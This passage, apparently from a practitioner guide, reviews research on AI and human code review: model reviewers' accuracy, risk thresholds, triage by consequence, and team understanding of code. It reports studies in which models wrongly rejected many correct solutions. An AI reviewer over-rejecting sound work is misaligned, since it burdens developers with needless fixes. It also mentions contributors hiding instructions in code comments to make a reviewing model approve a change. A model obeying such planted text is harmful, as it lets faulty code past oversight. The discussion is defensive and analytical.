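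| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14–7.48 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57–6.91 |

Three different models did no better than one model run three times. Asking a single model for a longer list of issues worked better than either and was much cheaper. This advantage may not last, since Opus 5 already wrote long lists and gained almost nothing from the prompt. Most of the pull requests predate coding agents, so the comparison shows little about whether a model is especially likely to overlook its own mistakes.

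Panickssery and colleagues (2024) also found that models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. This could make a model lenient towards its own code, but the contest results are mixed. Opus 4.7 corrected only three of its own solutions, while GPT-5.5 corrected 21. Self-review is nevertheless usual when agents review agents' code in public projects. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that the agent was reviewing its own code in 94.0% of the 928 review conversations that an agent had started about agent-written code.

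On this evidence, a team should choose the strongest reviewer it can afford and always start a new session for the review. If two models are about equally strong, using the one that didn't write the code costs nothing extra and may avoid some shared mistakes.

### Rejecting correct code

A model asked to look for faults may report them in correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 small programming tasks. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each solution met the written requirement.

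When GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in one collection of tasks. When it also had to explain its answer and fix any fault, it rejected 73.2%. In a second collection, the rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, while the number of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, but the share of correct solutions each rejected in the first collection rose by about ten percentage points when they had to propose fixes.

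In almost half of the 4,190 explanations for these false rejections, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some rejections may have been fair, because a short task description can leave the expected behaviour unclear. The models are also old and the functions short, so the exact rates don't apply to current reviewing agents. But the result is a reason to avoid prompts that assume a fault, such as "Find and fix the bugs in this change".

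Jin and Chen propose using the reviewer's own fix to test its objection. Suppose a model objects that the checkout's retries could charge a customer twice, and supplies a corrected version. The team runs both versions through its existing test, in which the first two requests fail. If both charge the customer once, that test doesn't support the objection. A concrete result also makes the decision depend less on the model's judgment. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, even weak reviewers mostly judged patches correctly once they had official test results.

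Rejecting a faulty change for the wrong reason doesn't help the developer much either. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) compared reviewers' comments with the actual faults in wrong patches. Every model tested named the fault more often when given a larger reasoning budget. The comparison is exploratory because language models sorted the comments. Extra reasoning can be expensive. In tests by Yang and colleagues, raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

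### Risk estimates that change with the stated costs

Some teams ask a model how likely a change is to fail and approve it if the risk is low enough. The acceptable risk depends on what mistakes cost:

```
reject if  p ≥ R / (A + R)

p = probability that the change is defective
A = cost of accepting a defective change
R = cost of rejecting a good one
```

If accepting a defective change is as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the limit on acceptable risk is 50%. If it is ten times as harmful, the limit falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The same 20% risk is therefore acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

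In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their probability estimates separate from their decisions. They took 360 issues from Python projects, each with one patch that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked four models for a probability and a decision. When they changed only the stated cost ratio, from 1:1 to 10:1, the probability estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down.

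Most of that movement probably came from asking twice, since the estimates also varied when Kudum and colleagues repeated an identical prompt. The costs accounted for only about two to seven points beyond this variation, and for DeepSeek's model, chance could explain the whole difference. The effect was clearest with Mistral's model. In 37 of 80 cases where a separate model had raised no warning, Mistral's model gave exactly the limit printed in the prompt as its estimate. It never gave that number when the prompt didn't contain it.

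The models' decisions were worse than their estimates would suggest. With one good and one bad patch per issue, a reviewer that rejects everything has an average penalty of 1. Under the 10:1 policy, the four models had average penalties between 1.37 and 3.74 because they accepted too many failing patches. GPT-5.5 had the highest penalty when the prompt mentioned penalties, although its estimates were the best of the four when the prompt didn't mention them.

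Kudum and colleagues recommend asking for the probability without mentioning costs and letting ordinary code apply the limit. This reduced the losses. At equal costs, their full system, which added the second model's risk score, accepted 58% to 68% of the patches at a lower average cost than rejecting everything. At 10:1 it accepted none, because the estimates were too poor to justify approving changes where a mistake would be serious. However, the models couldn't run code, and half of the patches were defective, which is probably more than in most projects. Teams using such scores should ask several times and check past scores against what later happened to the changes.

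### Model reviewers in public projects

Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Over 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People asked more questions, and 31% of their comments on other people's code were about understanding the change, such as why it removed a certain test component. They also passed on knowledge, such as which existing file to follow, in 4% to 6% of their comments on human or agent code.

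Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of the 88,011 made by agents. That works out to about 14,500 adopted suggestions from people and 14,600 from agents, but developers also had to deal with about 73,000 agent suggestions that they didn't adopt.

Some of the unadopted suggestions were still useful. Zhong and colleagues read 383 that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in another way, so the agent had probably noticed something real. The agents were nearly always reviewing code submitted by people, and newer agents may be more accurate.

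A later study by the same team, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), compared 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from before and after 207 projects introduced AI reviewers. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell by 2.5 days (from 8.5) in projects that introduced agents gradually, and by 4.5 days (from 10.4) in those that switched to agents quickly. It didn't fall in a third group, which had relied heavily on simpler model reviewers from the start.

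Review quality didn't improve, but the study measured it by warning signs in the review process, not by bugs. The signs include missing descriptions, very large changes, and having the same reviewer for at least half of an author's pull requests. After AI reviewers arrived, 69% to 76% of the pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from the repeated-reviewer sign, which a project will trigger almost automatically if it runs one bot on every pull request. So the study is only weak evidence of worse review, though it is good evidence of faster decisions.

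In most of the faster reviews, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment, which may explain how the time was saved. After one such summary of a bug fix, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by agents, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The agents' reviews may not be the cause, since maintainers may ignore pull requests they don't want, leaving only agents to review them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found 12,975 agent-written pull requests with a recorded review. In 58.8% of them, every recorded reviewer was an agent, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

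### Should people stop reviewing routine changes?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should take over code review from people because they can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. Monperrus also argues that mandatory human review of agents' code can't keep pace with the agents and gives little assurance, since people approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. An earlier version of the essay proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people see a summary and step in only when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high. People would still have to approve unusual designs and regulated code.

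Parts of this argument have good support. Human reviewers made few comments about serious defects long before coding agents existed, and Opus 5 found many bugs that they had missed. The short reply from the person who could not reproduce the bug is the kind of approval Monperrus describes. If a person only glances at a change, a model's review probably finds more bugs.

There is less evidence for removing the person altogether. The essay contains no new data, and the earlier version lists a controlled comparison of agents and people as future work. The essay also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, yet the models in the experiment by Kudum and colleagues gave different estimates for identical prompts. Monperrus's main remedy for defects that one agent misses is to require several agents to agree before approval. This would catch more bad changes but could also block more good ones,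 and someone would have to sort out the blocked changes. Relying on agents to report their uncertainty is risky when a model can endorse a faulty condition because a comment states the condition correctly.

A contributor could also deceive the reviewing model with a hidden instruction to approve the change, placed in a comment or other text the model will read. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. A project that accepts code from strangers therefore shouldn't merge it on a model's approval alone.

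Yang and colleagues conclude that their results support review without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Kamalı and colleagues would use agents throughout the process but keep people at the decision points, partly so that the team continues to understand its code. The exception Yang and colleagues allow seems justified for a change like a spelling correction in a help page. It would not cover the checkout change, which is only a few lines long but affects payments.

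For the checkout, the model would also lack information that nobody has written down. If the rule that the shop must charge the current exchange rate exists only in a colleague's memory, the model can't check the code against it. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, suggestions in which people passed on project knowledge had the highest adoption rate, 75.8%, and agents hardly ever made suggestions of this kind. A team can add such rules to the reviewer's instructions, but first someone has to notice that they are missing.

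A model also cannot be held accountable for the decision to merge. Monperrus replies that automated checks already block releases even though no named person is accountable for each verdict. But those checks mostly stop changes, and when they pass, a person usually still decides whether to merge. If a model makes that decision too, and the merged code charges a shop's customers twice, nobody at the shop will have judged the risk acceptable.

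## Deciding how much human attention to spend and whether to approve

If a person decides whether to merge, the team has to settle how much of that person's time each change should get. Surveys record what reviewers say they do with code from a model, while experiments and project records show some of what they actually do. These differ too much for a team to base its rules on surveys alone.

### What reviewers say they require

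Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI. Initially, 64.9% trusted the AI changes less, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI changes more. The table shows their main answers about approval.

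| Question | Answer | Changes by people | Changes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most often convinces you that you have checked enough? | My own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| | Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| | An explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| What do you do if one part is probably right but you can't verify it in time? | Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
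| | Block approval until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| | Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| | Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

Chance could explain the differences for explanations and for asking another reviewer, but not the others.

To check difficult logic, 65.0% of respondents run or inspect tests when AI wrote the change, compared with 52.1% when a person did. The share who partly rewrite the logic themselves is also higher for AI-written changes, at 20.5% compared with 11.1%. Respondents use tests more to investigate AI-written changes but are less willing to treat passing tests as grounds for approval, which is reasonable because agents' tests often check too little. They prefer to base approval on having reasoned through the critical cases, but a reviewer may miss a case, and nobody else can see which ones they considered.

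The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. The question about people always came first, and the question about AI was on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers were comparing the two. Even so, when asked what convinces them, about half gave the same answer for people and AI.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) has the same problem, and treats its differences as upper limits. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For all eight kinds of change, more respondents rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (146 lower, 21 higher). Yet refactoring is one of the easier changes to check without an author, because differential testing suits it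 well. A test won't show whether the reorganisation was worth doing, though.

### What developers at one large company report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account of how review has changed. It draws on interviews with 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The paper does not name the company studied, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the work during an internship there.

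Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now deal with many small faults before a person looks at the code. But the shift is partly forced on reviewers, who may first learn of a design when the code is already finished. Of the respondents, 44% agreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed.

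The survey also asked how often reviewers encounter particular problems and whether this has changed since developers began writing code with AI. The remaining respondents in each row saw no change.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
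| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| I lacked the author's reasoning that I needed to review effectively | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description did not give the context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |

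One interviewee described a subtly incorrect AI fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone normally views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

The row about the author's reasoning is the most surprising. If losing that reasoning were making reviews much harder, respondents should have reported the problem more often than before, but about as many reported it less often as more often. The figures for testing show no clear change either, and descriptions have improved. Newman and colleagues' interviewees suggested that AI may have led more pull requests to have tests and descriptions at all.

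The missing reasoning may still do harm, for several reasons. The respondents were reviewing colleagues' work, so they usually had someone to ask, and many of the changes must have come from developers who used AI but understood the result. Reviewers may also have recovered the reasoning through extra work, since 42% spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often than before, while 25% did so less often. Only 242 to 317 people answered each of these comparisons, so the survey could have missed a modest change. Still, the result counts against assuming that lost reasoning is the main obstacle in a company like this one. There is much clearer evidence that changes have become larger and reviews more hurried.

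The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents on some points. They complained that authors passed comments to an agent, which then failed to act on them properly. In the survey, 31% said authors left their comments unaddressed less often than before, and 24% said more often. Newman and colleagues think developers with heavy review loads may see more of the problem.

More than half of the respondents (56%) said keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Respondents who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, even though most said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). The most likely explanation is that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review. Many were also uneasy about relying on AI reviewers, and 46% worried at least half the time that their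 own review had become insufficient.

When asked which measures helped most, respondents most often chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them (27%) and giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). These are opinions from one company, and only about 9% of those invited responded.

### What reviewers do

In experiments, reviewers treat AI-written and human-written code more alike than the surveys suggest. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed code revision, which was labelled as written by a person or by AI. According to the summary by Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but the code's complexity did. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

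This kind of revision is a small suggestion that a developer can accept with one click. Reviewers of a whole pull request also consider who submitted it and whether that person can answer questions, so knowing that AI wrote the code may matter more. An older experiment by Huang found that 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often. But for stopping incorrect code, the experiment by Singh and colleagues supports asking for simpler changes more than adding an AI label.

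Labeling code as AI-written may affect how long reviewers look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before the AI tools of 2021 became available, but the researchers presented some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

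Participants looked at labelled code for longer, mainly when it was complicated. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a 25-line passage. The label included a prompt, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with it. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as they did without the label. Short jumps indicate close, line-by-line reading, so the researchers conclude that participants read for longer but no more thoroughly.

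Many participants believed otherwise, and several said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not confirm this. A test manager trusted AI code more than human code and reported paying it little attention, but still spent more time on the labelled passages. A game developer said strange code looks worse when AI wrote it, because if a person had gone to the effort of writing it, "there's probably a reason behind it". Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults.

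Project records give a rough idea of how often people review agents' changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, examined 33,596 pull requests from agents. In most of them, either nobody left a review or only agents did. People visibly took part in 15.9%.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones, which doesn't support the conclusion that people neglect agents' work. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of those on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human changes. These figures don't count silent approvals, so how much people actually read is unknown.

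*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found similar results in pull requests up to August 2025. Only 1,501 of 6,819 merged changes by agents had any review comments, and projects accepted about 74% without modifying the agent's code. Developers with less experience in a project were more likely to merge an agent's change without running the automated checks.

Reviewers' limited time also affects how much companies gain from coding agents. Newman and colleagues cite research by He on a medium-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The review load grew as much as the output did, and AI review largely replaced human review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI has greatly increased the amount of code written, but released software has increased by less, which they attribute to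 human bottlenecks in the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the amount of AI effort used per unit of human effort rises by only about 2.5%. AI effort is therefore a poor substitute for the human work needed to release software. The estimate covers the whole process, so it does not show how much of the delay comes from review.

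### Sorting changes before reading them

Reviewers used to decide how closely to read partly by who had written the change. An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said that this no longer works, and that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get. Few teams have time for that. A more practical approach is to sort changes by what could go wrong, using three properties that a reviewer can establish without knowing the author:

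- Consequence. What happens, and to whom, if the change is wrong?
- Reversibility. Can the team undo the harm, or only the code? Restoring the old version of the checkout takes minutes, but it does not refund customers whom the shop has charged twice.
- Available checks. Is there a check that the reviewing side can run and that would fail if the change were wrong?

For the online shop, the result might look like this:

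| Change | If it is wrong | Undoing it | Available check | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on a help page | A customer sees a mistake | Immediate | Preview of the page | A glance, or none |
| New filter in an internal sales report | Staff misread last week's sales | Easy once someone notices | Comparison with the unfiltered totals | Read the filter and the comparison |
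| Retries in the checkout | The shop charges customers twice | Refunds and apologies | Test with failing requests | Full reading |
| Deletion of old order records | The shop loses data it needs | Impossible without a backup | Trial run on a copy | Full reading, with a second person who knows the data |

Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, also considers how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that one developer will discard next week may need very little review, even if the same diff would deserve a full reading in the shop's main program.

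The reviewer should sort pull requests by the files and lines in the diff, because the title and description can omit changes. The checkout change contained an unexplained block that altered price rounding. If its title had been "Tidy up log files", a reviewer who relied on the title would have put a pricing change in the lowest category. A pull request belongs in the category of its riskiest part. This rule also gives submitters a reason to split a mixed pull request, since the harmless part can then go through quickly.

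In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of developers said they now assess risk to decide how much attention a change needs, and 40% said they order their review queue by importance or by where they can contribute most. No one has tested whether these practices catch more defects than reading everything in order of arrival.

### Limiting the size of a change

There is fairly good indirect evidence for limiting the size of changes. Developers accepted more incorrect code when it was complex, and large changes were the most common problem in the survey. Yet only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes above a certain size or complexity.

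None of these studies establishes a correct line limit, and line count can be a poor measure of how hard a change is to check. Renaming something in 200 places may be easier to check than three new lines that decide when to retry a payment. A better test is whether the reviewer can list the change's critical cases and work through each one in a single sitting. If not, the reviewer returns the change to be split before reading further.

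Splitting a large change helps only if the team can test and undo each part separately. Interviewees described several unfinished pull requests that depended on one another, which made it impossible to know what merging any one of them would do. If an agent divides a change into ten parts that work only together, the reviewer still has to understand all ten at once.

### Deciding what to read in full

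In a full reading, the reviewer goes through every changed line and the existing code it affects, and can say what happens in each critical case. For the checkout, these cases include a bank server that answers late, one that never answers, and one that accepts a request but loses the reply. The reviewer should write the cases down so that a colleague can notice if one is missing.

Changes that handle money, permissions, personal data or deletion usually deserve a full read by a person. So do changes whose faults no available check would reveal, even if they look unimportant. In other changes, the reviewer can read the risky part fully and leave the rest to automated checks and a model reviewer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they focus on within a change. Newman and colleagues warn that tools that suggest where to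 look may make reviewers less able to find defects on their own, which is another reason for reviewers to note their own concerns before seeing the suggestions.

### What an hour of review is worth

A simple calculation helps to decide whether a full reading is worthwhile. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 5% risk that a change is defective, an hour of review costs 100, and the reviewer would catch half of such defects. The expected saving depends on what a defect costs:

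```
saving = risk of a defect × catch rate × cost of a defect

0.05 × 0.5 × 500    =    12.50
0.05 × 0.5 × 50,000 = 1,250.00
```

The hour is a poor use of time if a defect costs 500 and an excellent one if it costs 50,000. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of defects people catch in agents' code, so it matters how much the answer depends on the assumed catch rate of 50%.

| Catch rate | Saving if a defect costs 500 | Saving if it costs 5,000 | Saving if it costs 50,000 | Defect cost at which the hour pays for itself |
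|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.50 | 25 | 250 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 62.50 | 625 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 12.50 | 125 | 1,250 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The catch rate hardly affects the decision when defects are very cheap or very expensive. If a defect costs 500, even a perfect reviewer would save only 25. If it costs 50,000, a reviewer who catches 4% of defects would justify the hour. If it costs 5,000, the reviewer has to catch at least 40%, so the size of the change can determine whether the review is worthwhile. If a long, complicated diff lowers the catch rate from 50% to 25%, the saving falls from 125 to 62.50, which is less than the review costs.

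Having a model review the code first reduces how much a human review saves. Suppose the model finds 64% of the defects, about the share that Claude Opus 5 found among bugs human reviewers had missed, and the submitter fixes them. The remaining risk is then 1.8%, and a person who catches half of the remaining defects saves, on average, 45 if a defect costs 5,000 and 450 if it costs 50,000. The real saving may be smaller, because the defects a model misses may also be hard for people to find. On these figures, the model's review could replace human review for the middle case but not for the expensive one.

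The calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. Reviewers sometimes send back sound changes. If they send back 10% of them, and each causes 200 of unnecessary work, the average review costs 19 more. When a team has more changes than it can review, an hour of review also costs more than the reviewer's pay, because that hour is no longer available for a riskier change. The omitted benefits are that reading code teaches the reviewer about the system and gives them a chance to mentor the code's author.

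A team can replace the invented figures with its own over time. To estimate the catch rate, it can count the defects found in review and those found after merging. If reviewers found 30 and another 20 turned up later, the catch rate was at most 60%, since some defects may still be undiscovered. To estimate the risk, the team can start from its rate of follow-up fixes and add the defects reviewers caught before merging.

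### Approving, asking for evidence or rejecting

After reading the code, the reviewer can approve the change if the remaining risk of a defect is below R / (A + R), where A is the cost of accepting a defective change and R is the cost of rejecting a sound one. This is the same limit used earlier for models' risk estimates. Suppose rejecting a sound change costs 500. If a defect in the sales report also costs 500, the reviewer can approve at any risk below 50%. If a defect in the checkout costs 50,000, the limit is about 1%.

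At a 5% risk, the checkout change is therefore not ready for approval, but it is also 95% likely to be sound. Rejecting it outright would usually be wasteful if one more check could settle the matter. Suppose a test with failing requests would expose nine out of ten defective versions and pass on every sound one. If it passes, the risk falls below the limit:

```
defective, but passes:  0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
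sound, and passes:      0.95 × 1.0 = 0.950
remaining risk:         0.005 / (0.005 + 0.950) = 0.5%
```

Passing a test would hardly change the estimate if most defective versions also pass it. An automated rejection would also hardly change it if the tool rejects sound changes almost as often as defective ones.

People rarely have exact probabilities, but the same reasoning works without them:

1. Reject the change, preferably before a detailed reading, if the project doesn't want it, if it duplicates other work, or if nobody can say what it should do.
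2. Return it if it is too large to review and the submitter can split it.
3. Ask for evidence if a particular result would change the decision. The request should name the check and the result that would be enough, and the reviewing side should run it.
4. Approve it if each line of the statement of intent has a check or a careful reading behind it, and the remaining doubts concern harm that would be small or easy to undo. Record those doubts in the pull request.

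Unclear responsibility for the code after merging is another reason to wait.

This rule is sometimes more lenient towards AI code than the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, many of whom said they would block an AI change over a doubt that they would only document in a human one. A doubt about the checkout justifies blocking the change, whoever wrote it. If the doubt is about how the sales report's filter treats sales made at midnight, it is enough to approve the change, leave a note and check the totals on Monday. Rahman and colleagues also warn that demanding extra checks from every AI change, regardless of the evidence already supplied, could waste reviewers' time and hold back good work.

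Requests for evidence also need a limit, because an agent can produce a new version faster than a person can read it. One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues described repeatedly trying to coach an agent through the pull request's author without getting a proper fix, which left "zero responsibility on the authors". If a second version still fails the check the reviewer named, the reviewer can close the pull request and ask the submitter to return once they have run the check themselves and can explain the result.

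## Keeping the team's understanding of the code

After approving a change, the team may have to repair and extend that code for years. If the online shop changes banks, for example, someone will need to know which parts of the checkout exist only because the old bank's server was slow. If a model wrote those parts and nobody studied them, the shop may never have had anyone who knew.

### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

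Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with the real world. He called this understanding a theory, a term borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and regarded the code and documentation as secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it takes the form it does. They can also see what a requested feature has in common with existing ones, and so where it belongs.

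Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major proposals it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

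Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. A new team can't revive it from documentation alone and would usually do better to rewrite it. He drew this broad conclusion from only two cases, the compiler and an industrial monitoring system whose long-standing programmers found faults using little but their own knowledge and the annotated code. The failure of the compiler's documentation doesn't prove that all documentation must fail. Barn and Clark object that it has to be possible to state a program's theory separately from the program.

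The compiler story gives more reason for optimism about review than Naur's conclusion suggests. The original programmers were in effect reviewing code proposals by strangers, and they did it very well because they already had the theory. A reviewer who knows the checkout can read a model's change and see whether it fits. Reading is much less likely to be enough if models also wrote most of the surrounding code, since the reviewer then has no theory to compare the change with. A team could reach that point gradually, through many changes that each looked reasonable.

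### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that lost its understanding of its own code in eight weeks. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. But none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

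Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, which is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, which is the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. The measures in the table are possible ones, not established tests.

| Debt | Where it lies | Example in the online shop | What a team could measure |
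|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Two retry functions do the same job | Duplicated code, or the time a newcomer needs to make a change |
| Cognitive | In people | Nobody can predict what happens if the bank's reply gets lost | How often team members predict the result of a test correctly |
| Intent | In missing records | Nobody knows why the shop must charge the current exchange rate | The share of past decisions with a reason on record |

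Intent debt is the easier of the two new kinds to measure. Sun and colleagues did something close to measuring it when they searched old project records for the rationale behind changes. The gaps they found show that intent debt existed before coding agents.

Cognitive debt is harder to measure because it can build up while all the tests pass. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources, most of them by practitioners. Some of these sources suggest watching for slower recovery from failures, but a team can recover slowly for many other reasons. A more direct proposal is a quarterly audit in which the team picks files that change often and checks whether two engineers can explain each one.

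Someone must then compare the explanations with the code, because a developer can sensibly explain how a feature should work without knowing how it actually works. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) did this in *Beyond the Prompt* with ten experienced developers who had used an agent on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, test results and understanding agreed. One of the other two passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the second passed few but explained it well. Ten people are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

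### What people learn and understand when a model writes the code

Experiments so far have mostly measured individuals, whereas Storey's concept of cognitive debt applies to teams. If one developer doesn't understand the checkout code, it does little harm as long as a colleague knows it well. The experiments are still relevant because a team can't share knowledge that none of its members acquired.

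*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run through an Anthropic fellowship, in which 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the chatbot and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The chatbot users were about two minutes faster on average, but chance could explain that.

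How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions to understand it, and averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

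In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood a particular program, which is different from learning a library. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap researchers conventionally call large.

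The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users started from better code, which made up for their weaker understanding. They also did not clearly do worse when they were shown a piece of their code and had to say how the site would behave if it changed, which people who maintain programs often have to work out. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the agent users knew less about their code, but not that they were worse at changing it the same day.

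Agent users who read the changes carefully still scored lower on the questions, on average, than people who had written the code themselves. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six whose edits went through without a separate approval, but the seven also knew more about web programming beforehand.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) included a condition closer to a reviewer's position. Each of the 35 participants wrote one small Java method by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers supplied a prepared solution for the third method, planted faults in all three, and had each participant look for them.

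| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Share of marked faults that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood the chatbot's code somewhat less well than their own but much better than code they had never seen. Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, which is worthwhile unless the missed faults do serious damage. Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, against 34% in the chatbot's code, an advantage that would probably fade within weeks. Ten participants admitted to checking the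 generated code only superficially, and one said they stopped once the tests passed and left any problems for their future self.

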